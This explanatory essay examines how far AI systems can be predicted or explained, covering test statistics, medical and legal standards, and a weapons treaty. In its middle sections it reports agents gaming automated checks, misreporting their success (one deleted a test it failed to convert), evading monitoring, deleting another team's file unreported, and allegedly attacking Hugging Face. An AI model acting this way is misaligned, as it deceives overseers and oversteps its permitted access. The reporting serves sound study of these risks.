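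The tester would need three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure per billion uses. At one test per second, that would take about 95 years, or five weeks on a thousand machines. A company might be able to run that many tests on a chatbot, but not on a surgical robot.

The rule also assumes that testers notice every failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to read its evaluation records and measure how often models cheated. It warned that the monitor may miss some instances, so the true rates could be higher. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and 3,000 tests without a detected failure allow up to two million failures in a billion uses.

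Developers often retrain a model after a test reveals a fault. The retrained model has different weights, so strictly speaking its count of clean tests restarts at zero. Someone who knew why the old model failed and what the retraining changed might have good reason to rely on some of the earlier tests, but that reason would come from the explanation, not from the rule.

### When use differs from the test

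The rule of three works only if the tests are like a random sample of the cases the system will face in use. Suppose another hospital's network is always right about images taken in the X-ray room but wrong about one in five taken at the bedside. All 3,000 test images came from the X-ray room, so the network made no errors. The hospital then uses it for every patient, and 1% of the images come from the bedside. The failure rate is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.2%, twice the rule's upper bound of 0.1%. If the hospital had tested a random sample of images from all its patients, about 30 of the 3,000 would have come from the bedside, and the chance of seeing no errors would have been only 0.25%.

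If the test had covered both kinds of image and the staff had recorded the kind of each one, they could have adjusted their forecast for any mixture of the two. With 10% of images from the bedside, for instance, they would have expected a 2% error rate. The forecaster with a map made a similar adjustment for the self-driving cars. This method doesn't require knowing why some cases are harder, but it works only for differences that somebody thought to record and for kinds of case that were in the test.

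A developer may test an AI agent alone while a customer uses a team of them, and the difference matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on how agents behave after seeing a teammate cheat, meaning pass an automated check without properly doing the task. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A forecast based on the 2% would be far too low for a team in which cheating had already begun. If half the agents had a cheating neighbour, the overall rate would be 23%.

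The spread of cheating also breaks the assumption that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A team of 3,000 agents provides far fewer separate pieces of evidence than 3,000 agents that never see each other's work, because one agent cheating early can affect what many of the others do.

Researchers can avoid the gap between tests and use by measuring real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions of agents writing code for people. In around 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent reported that it had finished converting a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. Agents evaded monitoring in a similar share of sessions.

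These figures come from real work, but developers can collect such data only after people start using the agents, when some of the harm may already have happened. The data are also of limited help with rare disasters. If a certain disaster had occurred in none of the 8,600 sessions, it could still, by the rule of three, happen as often as about once in 2,900 sessions.

### What a known cause adds

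Extrapolating means predicting how a system will behave in conditions unlike those in which anyone has observed it. This requires some reason to think that whatever made the system work before will still do so. Suppose engineers establish that a network recognises pneumonia from cloudy patches in the lungs. If a new scanner shows those patches just as clearly, they have a reason to expect the network to work with it before they test it on any new images.

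Even with the explanation, the engineers can't complete the argument until they check that the patches look the same in the new images, which they can do without running the network. They also have to assume that nothing else in the new images will interfere, which is harder to check because they can't list everything that might.

People can sometimes find a useful cause without looking inside a model. In some experiments, Vaid changed only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. A developer who knows this can predict trouble in an untested system where agents can see each other's rejected work. The developer also shouldn't rely on a reviewer who only catches the cheats.

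Hiding past cheats from the agents looks more promising, but it may not help with agents that have already seen one. When agents moved to a new problem with no earlier work to copy, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

A wrong explanation can be worse than none, because people may confidently extrapolate from it. Suppose the engineers think the network relies on the lungs when it really relies on the old scanner's mark. They may approve the new scanner after less testing than if they had admitted they didn't know. Covering the mark on some of the old images would expose the mistake.

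Mistakes of this kind have done harm in medicine. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the participants taking the supplements were developing cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group. Explanations of neural networks need testing too, especially since the tools that read a model's activations did not help observers predict its odd mistakes.

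### Cheating rates without causes

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of test results that includes how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

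A company choosing between those two models for similar work doesn't need to know why one cheats more. The gap between them is very large, even though the individual figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

The averages are less useful for predicting what a model will do in a particular job. A model that scores 4% might cheat every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or it might cheat 4% of the time in all of them. A company whose work resembles that one scenario would see cheating in every run in the first case and in about one run in 25 in the second. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so the company can check which case applies.

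Gray Swan's 25 scenarios can't show how a model behaves in kinds of work they don't cover. Gray Swan runs each test five times, but repeating a scenario doesn't provide information about different ones. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of everything companies ask agents to do, there would be a 7% chance that they missed a type of task that makes up a tenth of that work.

A low score can also have different causes. One model may rarely cheat because training has made it avoid cheating in general, while another may behave well only when it recognises a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. A model is then less likely to score well because it has already seen the answers, but it might still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test.

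One way to investigate is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

### Whether proven reliability is enough

Philosophers have debated whether a good track record can justify using a system in medicine that nobody can explain. Those who think it can point out that doctors already rely on track records in this way, as they did with aspirin before its mechanism was discovered in 1971. Doctors have also used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and it is still uncertain why it works.

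Medical explanations have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic breast cancer operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use, though researchers usually have a theory of why each one should work.

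Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor can be justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow its steps. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known answers, checks that the algorithm still works under small disturbances, its past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a reliable result doesn't by itself justify a treatment, because the doctor still has to consider what is desirable for the patient.

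Insisting on an explanation can also lead to deaths. Suppose an unexplained system misses 2% of pneumonia cases and an explainable one misses 4%. If doctors use the explainable system for 10,000 patients with pneumonia, they will miss 200 more cases.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021), Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but "still see reasons for fear". Durán and Jongsma write in *Response to our reviewers* that their critics' most prominent worry was whether reliability can serve as an alternative to transparency.

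The critics have a strong case when conditions change. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that estimated patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, and found that it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The rating was accurate, because hospitals typically sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it might have denied these patients the treatment that was keeping them alive. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight given to asthma and change it.

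A defender of reliability can rightly reply that the network had been shown to be reliable only at forecasting deaths under existing care, and that deciding who needs care was a new job that needed its own trial. But the hospital would have to realise that the job was different before it knew to run that trial. The trial could also have exposed the problem only through worse results for patients with asthma, whereas Caruana's team found it without one.

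Rare disasters are also difficult for defenders of reliability. A hospital that can tolerate a few failures can introduce a system gradually. After *n* closely supervised uses without a failure, the rule of three allows for about three failures on average in the next *n* uses, and the hospital can stop if it sees more than it can accept. This doesn't work if a single failure would be intolerable, such as a chatbot giving someone working instructions for a biological weapon.

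Engineers use what they know about materials and forces to calculate what load a bridge can carry, rather than building 3,000 copies and waiting to see whether any collapse. Critics of judging learned systems by their reliability can fairly ask for a similar analysis when a failure would be catastrophic. The best reply is that engineers know nearly all the causes that matter to a bridge, while researchers understand only parts of a large neural network. If researchers find and remove one process that could produce a dangerous answer, another may remain.

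People can sometimes prevent a disaster by understanding something much simpler than the network. Suppose a hospital uses a network to set the dose on a drug pump. Nobody can explain the network's choices, and after 3,000 uses without a fatal overdose, the rate of fatal overdoses could still be as high as one in a thousand. If engineers fit a mechanical stop that keeps the pump from delivering more than a safe amount, they can explain why the network can't cause an overdose as long as the stop works. The hospital would still have to rely on the network's record to judge how often the network gives too little.

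Such a stop is harder to build for a chatbot, because its dangerous and useful answers are both text. A program that tries to tell them apart is often another learned system with its own failure rate.

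## What the law asks for: foreseeability, reasons, or both

Suppose a hospital decides that its X-ray network is safe enough, and the network then misses a patient's pneumonia. If the patient sues for negligence, the court will ask whether the hospital could have foreseen such a mistake, but the patient won't have to show what went on inside the network. If a bank's software refuses the same man a loan, European law gives him a right to learn how it reached that decision, even if the bank knew in advance what the software would decide.

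The table shows which limit each of the main rules addresses and whether it was in force in early December 2026. The GDPR is the EU's data protection law, and the AI Act is its general law on artificial intelligence.

| Rule | What it requires | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Reasonable care against foreseeable kinds of harm | Prediction | In force in many countries |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Developers of high-risk systems must assess reasonably foreseeable risks | Prediction | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or later |
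| GDPR, Article 15 | Companies must tell people how they reached an automated decision | Explanation | In force since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Organisations that use high-risk systems must explain certain decisions | Explanation | Unclear before December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products | Lets courts manage without an explanation | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
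| Weapons treaty proposed by the Red Cross | A ban on weapons with effects that users can't understand, predict or explain | Both | No treaty yet |

### The kind of harm

People who carelessly injure someone have to pay compensation, but generally only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A standard American textbook, which Bathaee quotes, says that the defendant must have been able to foresee "the kind of harm that was actually suffered". The result of a case can therefore depend on how broadly the judges describe the harm.

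In Hughes v Lord Advocate, a 1963 British case, Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell down the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody would have expected a lamp to cause an explosion. But the judges held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child, even if not by an explosion.

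In Doughty v Turner, reported a year later, a factory worker lost his case. An asbestos-cement cover had slipped into a vat of molten liquid. A minute or two later it set off a chemical reaction that nobody knew was possible, and the liquid erupted over him. His lawyers argued that burns from a splash were foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. Lawyers still debate whether the two decisions are consistent.

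A hospital that knows its network is wrong about 3% of the time can foresee that it will miss some cases of pneumonia, though not which ones. That is enough for foreseeability, but the patient must also show that the hospital took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for this. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. If a second reading of each X-ray costs $10 and prevents one injury of $100,000 in every 5,000 images, it saves $20 per image on average, so the hospital should pay for it. The hospital can estimate all three numbers from records without explaining a single error.

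An individual doctor is in a harder position. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, points out that most AI systems at the time helped people make decisions rather than acting on their own. The doctor may know the network's error rate, but if she can't tell which readings are wrong, her only precaution may be to check them all, and then the network saves her no time. It is easier to blame the hospital for not arranging second readings than the doctor for trusting a particular reading.

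People who buy AI systems also depend on what developers tell them. According to Northeastern University's *Who is at fault*, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues identified four foreseeable points of failure in autonomous systems. One is that developers don't tell buyers about the many ways a robot might fail to recognise objects. If a developer knows that its delivery robot often fails to detect glass doors but doesn't tell the shopping centre that buys it, the developer can foresee collisions that the shopping centre can't.

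Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues from this difference that courts should also ask what the creators of an AI system would have known if they had tested it properly. People predict each other well because they share biology and experience, but AI systems fail in ways that people don't expect. Creators could find many of these failures by testing, yet they have little incentive to look if they are liable only for harm they foresaw.

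One of Rane's examples is a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury put about two-thirds of the blame on the driver and one-third on Tesla, although Rane writes that it found Tesla's argument unconvincing. The jury could hold both responsible because Tesla had reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching the road, even if it could not have predicted that crash.

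### Intent and causation

Bathaee argues that opaque AI undermines the tests of intent and causation that much American law relies on. Some of these tests depend on whether a person could predict what the AI would do. Market manipulation, for example, typically requires that a trader meant to move the price, and he can hardly have meant his program to do something he couldn't foresee.

Other tests depend on why someone acted. A monopolist that refuses to deal with a rival can defend itself by showing a legitimate business reason. Bathaee imagines a software company that uses AI to remove features that slow its product down. The AI removes one that a competitor relies on. If nobody can find out why, he argues, nobody can tell whether the company was improving its product or hurting its competitor.

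Gervais and Nay (2026) reply in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never depended simply on what someone was thinking. Courts routinely infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Tschider adds in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people control the choices behind an AI product, from selecting the data to testing and tuning. Without tracing anything inside the network, a court in Bathaee's example could read the instructions the company gave the AI, ask whether managers expected the competitor's feature to be removed, and measure whether the product ran faster without it.

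Bathaee expects the company to say that it had no idea which features the AI would remove. If that is true, the company did not intend to harm its competitor, and a test of intent should clear it. The more serious worry is that a company might choose an opaque system because it expects the system to do what its managers could not lawfully order.

In another of Bathaee's examples, an investor's AI buys shares in a company that lied about its research. To win a fraud case, the investor must show that it relied on the lie. Bathaee accepts that an expert might show this by changing the inputs to a stored copy of the AI, but says this would be impossible with a strong black box.

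That seems too pessimistic. The expert could run the copy with and without the false statement, and compare whether it bought the shares each time. If the AI's choices involve chance, she could run each version a hundred times. She would have to decide what to do about other inputs the lie had affected, such as the share price, but the same difficulty arises with a human investor. The case is much harder if the investor didn't keep a copy, but a rule on keeping records could address that.

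Explaining the AI would not solve every problem Bathaee describes. In 1976 the US Supreme Court held in Washington v. Davis that a neutral law with a discriminatory effect is unconstitutional only if someone intended to discriminate. Bathaee imagines a judge who follows the advice of an AI trained on past sentences. If those sentences were biased, the AI might recommend longer ones for people from certain postcodes, and a defendant could show that effect but not that anyone intended it.

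Suppose the judge had instead used a published scorecard that added two years for those postcodes. Anyone could explain the sentence, but the defendant would still have to prove that somebody meant to discriminate. The intent requirement is therefore the main obstacle in this case, rather than the opacity of the AI.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, would avoid intent by using objective standards, already familiar in many areas of law. A court would compare the conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. This works well for deciding who pays compensation but is harder to accept for serious crimes, because a careless person might go to prison for an offence that the law reserves for people who meant to commit it.

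Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When an AI only assists a person, courts would mainly consider what that person intended and could foresee. When the AI acts on its own, courts would consider how transparent it was, what limits its makers and users put on it, and how closely they monitored it. A court can examine the limits and monitoring even when nobody can explain the AI's decisions.

### California's suit against OpenAI

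On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and, in the next paragraph, that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". No court has decided whether these claims are true.

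The two allegations are compatible because they are about different levels of detail. A farmer with a bad-tempered bull can't predict when it will next charge or at whom. For that reason, he should foresee that somebody may get hurt if he leaves the gate open. Similarly, if a company knows its agents are capable of causing harm, being unable to predict what they will do gives it more reason to expect that some of them may cause it.

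California would therefore have to establish what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before July. The complaint alleges that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it ignored or missed signs of trouble in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Only the incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would help to show that another was foreseeable. The judge will also know what happened, and in Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the outcome made events seem more predictable than they had been.

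OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This objection is about fairness and doesn't show that the attack was unforeseeable. If other laboratories had identified the problem before July, that could even help California show that the attack was foreseeable.

California is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices, not negligence, so the court may not apply the usual negligence test. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information that investigators need to understand what went wrong. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports. California can argue that the attack was foreseeable without explaining why each agent took part. But an explanation would help the state decide which changes to demand, since a safeguard against one cause may not work against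 another.

### Risks that developers must look for

Article 9 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for risks in advance, whereas a negligence case usually begins after somebody has suffered harm. The developer must identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. The developer must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes use that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems.

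If a developer had reason to expect customers to run hundreds of agents together, testing one agent alone would not meet this duty. Cheating spread between agents in Vaid's experiments, so a developer would find it hard to call that risk unforeseeable. Article 9 also requires developers to evaluate risks revealed by data collected after the product goes on sale.

None of this requires the developer to explain how the system works internally. Article 13 separately requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their output. A developer could comply with either article while violating the other.

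But these duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole.

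### A right to reasons

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her this information. A second court, which had to enforce the ruling, wasn't sure what the company should do, so it asked the EU's highest court.

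In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in case C-203/22 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, the description must let the person understand which of her personal data the company used in the decision and how. Giving her a complicated formula is not enough. The Court suggested that the company could meet the requirement by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

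An explanation of this kind would also pass Woodward's test. The lender in the earlier example could tell its first applicant that she would have got the loan if she had not missed a payment. A printout of the lender's software would not satisfy her or the Court.

The Court's answer concerns the input question of which features of the case mattered. It doesn't require a company to say which neurons produced the result or why training produced them. So a lender can lawfully use a neural network without understanding how it works internally, if the lender can find out how the applicant's data affected the decision.

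The words "actually applied" rule out some convenient substitutes. A lender might train a short decision tree to imitate its network and send applicants the tree's reasons. If the tree and the network reach the same decision for different reasons, the lender would be describing a procedure it did not use. Asking a language model to explain its own decision carries a similar risk. One model that Karvonen and colleagues tested cited the user's opinion almost as often when that opinion had made no difference to its decision as when it had.

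A company can breach this duty even if its decisions are fully predictable. A phone company could run every application through a copy of its software the night before it decides, so that its staff know exactly whom the software will refuse. But if a customer asks why she was refused and the staff can tell her only that the software refused her, the company hasn't given her the information she has a right to.

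A lender can also explain a decision that it couldn't predict. If it retrains its software every night, it may not know on Monday whether the software will approve a certain customer on Friday. But if it keeps a copy of each version, it can still work out afterwards how the customer's data affected Friday's decision, and so comply with Article 15.

A truthful explanation of the procedure lets a customer challenge the decision, point out a mistake in her data or complain to a regulator, but it doesn't make the decision fair.

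Companies sometimes object that their methods are trade secrets, but the ruling doesn't allow them to refuse automatically on that ground. As Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes, a court or authority can examine the disputed information in private and decide how much the person may see. This deals with opacity due to secrecy but doesn't help if the company doesn't know the answer itself.

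The duty in Article 15 is clearest when a decision is fully automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If a bank employee refuses a loan based on an AI system's credit score, the applicant can ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

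It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The 2026 amendment postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 86 was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A bank could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring.

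### Proof without an explanation

Injured people may also need an explanation to prove what caused their injury. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes this easier. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. As under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products even if it took every care. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

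Suppose a diabetic woman uses an insulin pump with a neural network that sets the dose. One night her blood sugar falls dangerously low. She suspects the pump, but she can't show how the network chose the dose, and the manufacturer may not be able to either.

In such a case, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the point is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

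She could show that it is likely by using records of other patients. Suppose that, in a typical year, 10 in every 1,000 users of this pump have such an attack, compared with 2 in every 1,000 users of older pumps. If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 8 of the 10 attacks would not have happened with an older pump. The chance that the new pump made the difference in her case is therefore about

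(10 − 2)/10 = 80%

The directive doesn't say how high the probability must be, but 80% gives her claim strong initial support. The records also suggest that the pump is less safe than patients are entitled to expect, which is how the directive defines a defect. Like an aspirin trial before 1971, her evidence can show that the product made a difference without showing how.

The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance with a log showing that the pump delivered the right dose that night. This is easier for a company that understands its product, so the lack of an explanation disadvantages the manufacturer as well as the patient. Bathaee, discussing the investor's fraud case, objects that shifting the burden of proof only shifts the problem to the other party. For the pump, that shift seems reasonable, because the manufacturer chose the design, has the weights and can run experiments,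 while the patient has only the pump.

The directive treats secrecy separately. If the claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A manufacturer also has a defence if it can prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. Proving that its own engineers did not know is not enough. A manufacturer that keeps updating its software may control it for years after the sale, so it also has to keep up with later discoveries. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

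A defect can surprise everyone and still be discoverable. Hardly anyone expected that training a model on insecure code would make it praise Nazis, but Betley's team found out by asking the finished model a few open-ended questions. A company that sold such a model without asking such questions could not easily claim that the defect was undiscoverable. It also wouldn't matter that nobody could yet explain the defect. If tests show that an insulin pump gives double doses in hot weather, the maker has discovered the defect, even if nobody knows the cause.

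Bathaee opposes holding developers liable without fault because, he argues, people can't take precautions against effects they can't foresee. But the pump's maker can decide how much insurance to buy, what price to charge and whether to sell the pump at all. For that it needs only a rough estimate of how often the pump will fail, which it can get from trials. His objection is stronger for a new kind of failure, because without a record an insurer would have little basis for setting a premium.

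### "And" or "or" in a ban on weapons

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The ICRC wants states to ban "unpredictable" autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Its definition of "unpredictable" includes both limits, on prediction and on explanation, and a small change in wording could alter which weapons the treaty would ban.

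In its summary, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) proposes a ban on weapons that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. The recommendation later in the paper uses "and", as the ICRC's 2021 position did. The ICRC doesn't comment on the wording and may not intend a difference in meaning.

In strict logic, "and" and "or" have very different effects here. A man who cannot read *and* write may still be able to do one of them, while a man who cannot read *or* write can do neither. A ban on weapons that people cannot understand, predict *and* explain therefore covers any weapon that fails at least one of the three conditions. With "or", it covers only weapons that fail all three. Of the eight possible combinations of conditions met and failed, "and" bans seven and "or" bans one.

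The table applies both wordings to four hypothetical weapons. For brevity, it treats understanding a weapon and explaining it as the same thing.

| Weapon | Can users predict its effects? | Can they explain them? | With "and" | With "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gun that shoots down missiles by fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| A thoroughly tested missile that uses a neural network to recognise radar stations | Yes | No | Banned | Allowed |
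| A swarm of drones that follow simple written rules but affect each other's movements | No | Yes | Banned | Allowed |
| A weapon that keeps learning during an attack | No | No | Banned | Banned |

Many people would take "cannot read and write" to mean that the man can do neither, and a lawyer could take "cannot understand, predict or explain" to mean that failing any one condition is enough. On those readings, each wording has the meaning that strict logic gives the other. States negotiating a treaty should therefore say directly whether a weapon must fail one condition or all of them.

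The ICRC's reasons count against permitting the swarm. Under the laws of war, soldiers must direct attacks at military targets and limit the effects on civilians. A commander can't do this without knowing what the swarm will do, and an explanation after the attack doesn't protect the people it hit. According to the paper, users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty".

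The ICRC is especially doubtful about swarms whose behaviour can be forecast only as a range of probabilities. But artillery crews also work with probabilities, since shells fired from the same gun land in slightly different places. The important factors are how wide the spread is and who is inside it. A commander may accept that a shell could land anywhere within 50 metres of its target when the target is a warship at sea, but not when it is a tank beside a school.

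Landmines show that knowing how a weapon works isn't enough. The ICRC describes them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A soldier can explain a pressure mine completely and can predict that it will explode when someone steps on it, but not whether that person will be an enemy soldier or a child. In 1997 a large majority of states agreed to ban mines designed to go off when a person triggers them.

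The neural-network missile is the difficult case. Its users can predict its effects, and the dispute is about whether they also need to explain them.

### What a soldier needs to know

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes predictability from understandability. It summarizes the common view as a demand that AI should "do what we expect it to do" and a demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. The missile meets the first demand but not the second.

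Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that foreseeing what a weapon will do usually matters more to the people who use it than knowing the reasons for what it does. Armies have used some autonomous weapons for decades, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, and many contain no AI. A soldier can use one responsibly if she knows when it will work and when it won't, even if she couldn't design or repair it.

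For more complex systems, Wood compares soldiers who work with AI to handlers who work with animals. A handler can learn how a dog will react in a search without being able to fully explain its behaviour. Wood thinks explanations mainly help engineers, who design the system and find out why it has gone wrong. He also warns that soldiers may trust a system too much because it comes with explanations, much as the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study became more confident without clearly becoming more accurate.

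His argument is persuasive when soldiers use a weapon in the conditions where they trained with it, but an enemy has good reason to change those conditions. The ICRC notes that opponents may hack or deceive autonomous weapons, which makes the weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. If the missile's network recognises radar stations partly by the bare ground around them, an enemy who discovers this could make a hospital's car park look like a target. Engineers who knew what the network relied on could warn the soldiers, whose own experience might not reveal the danger.

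Explanations also matter to the lawyers who review weapons. The ICRC says that a reviewer must be able to assess whether a weapon meets the requirements that apply before and after an attack. If a missile hits a hospital, investigators will want to know why, and a record of accurate strikes can't show whether the network mistook the building for a radar station, someone entered the wrong coordinates, or the enemy deceived the system.

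States could address the two needs with separate rules. One would ban any weapon whose effects users can't predict well enough to protect civilians, even if someone could explain them clearly afterwards. The other would require armies to keep the records and expertise they need to review weapons and investigate attacks. Under these rules, the neural-network missile could be lawful if tests covered the conditions of its use, including attempts to deceive it, and if investigators could find out which features of a target had triggered a strike. They might do this by running a stored copy of the network on altered images, even if they couldn't say what each neuron did.

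## Whether people can consent to systems they cannot predict or explain

A company can obey every law on AI without asking the people its systems affect for their consent. Yampolskiy argues that people couldn't validly consent to advanced AI even if a company asked them. He concludes that developers are experimenting on all of humanity without its consent.

### The argument in steps

Yampolskiy made part of this argument in 2023, as chatbots were spreading. The magazine article *Despite Doomsday Warnings* quotes him as saying that companies are "running an experiment on 8 billion people" and that he doesn't think any of us agreed to it.

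Roman Yampolskiy gave a fuller version of this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024. Fridman said that policymakers accept 30,000 to 40,000 deaths a year on American roads because of the benefits of driving, and that they could weigh the benefits and harms of AI in the same way. Yampolskiy replied that they would need data to do this, and that if AI is unpredictable, unexplainable and uncontrollable, nobody can weigh trillions of dollars of new wealth against an unknown number of deaths. He said people couldn't agree to the experiment even if they wanted to, because "they cannot give informed consent".

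The argument has five steps:

1. Valid consent requires knowing what one agrees to.
2. Nobody can predict or explain advanced AI.
3. So nobody can validly consent to it.
4. Companies that deploy it are running an experiment on everyone it affects.
5. So they are experimenting on people without valid consent.

Step 2 goes beyond what Yampolskiy's two impossibility proofs establish. Step 1 is ambiguous, because knowing what one agrees to could mean knowing what may happen and how likely it is, which requires prediction, or knowing why the system acts as it does, which requires an explanation. The conclusion also contains a separate complaint, that nobody asked people whether they want the system. That could be true even if they knew everything about it.

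### How much a person has to understand

Bioethicists have worked on defining valid consent since the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is valid only if the person is sufficiently capable of deciding, sufficiently informed and acting voluntarily. The difficulty is saying how much information is sufficient.

Valid consent can't require complete understanding, because a great deal of ordinary medical research would then lack it too. The bioethicist Joseph Millum cites copious data showing that many people in medical studies don't understand key facts about the study they have joined. He adds that even the strictest defenders of the usual view of consent can accept that researchers must disclose some information that participants need not understand.

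Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer suggest a more useful test, which PRIM&R's *From the Director: Informed Consent, Fair Transaction, and Fond Remembrance* describes. On this view, ignorance matters when it keeps a person from seeing a serious disadvantage. Many participants wrongly believe a study will give each of them the treatment that suits them best. If they can expect some benefit and no predictable harm, it seems unfair to turn them away for this mistake. But in a trial that compares an experimental antidepressant with a placebo, the same mistake invalidates their consent, because they don't realise they may go without the standard treatment.

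James Stacey Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that ignorance can undermine a person's consent without making her decision any less autonomous. Suppose a man buys a home robot without knowing that it sometimes leaves the gas on. Buying it was his own decision, but he didn't consent to the danger from the gas.

People can also lack a concept they would need to explain a risk. A footnote in Taylor's article mentions the eighteenth-century surgeon who didn't know how to sterilise his operating theatre because he had no concept of sterilisation. He couldn't have warned his patients about germs, but he and they knew that many people died of fever after an amputation, so they could take that risk into account without being able to explain it. A superintelligence would be the first of its kind, so people would have no earlier cases to learn from.

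### A drug, a trial, a lottery and a factory

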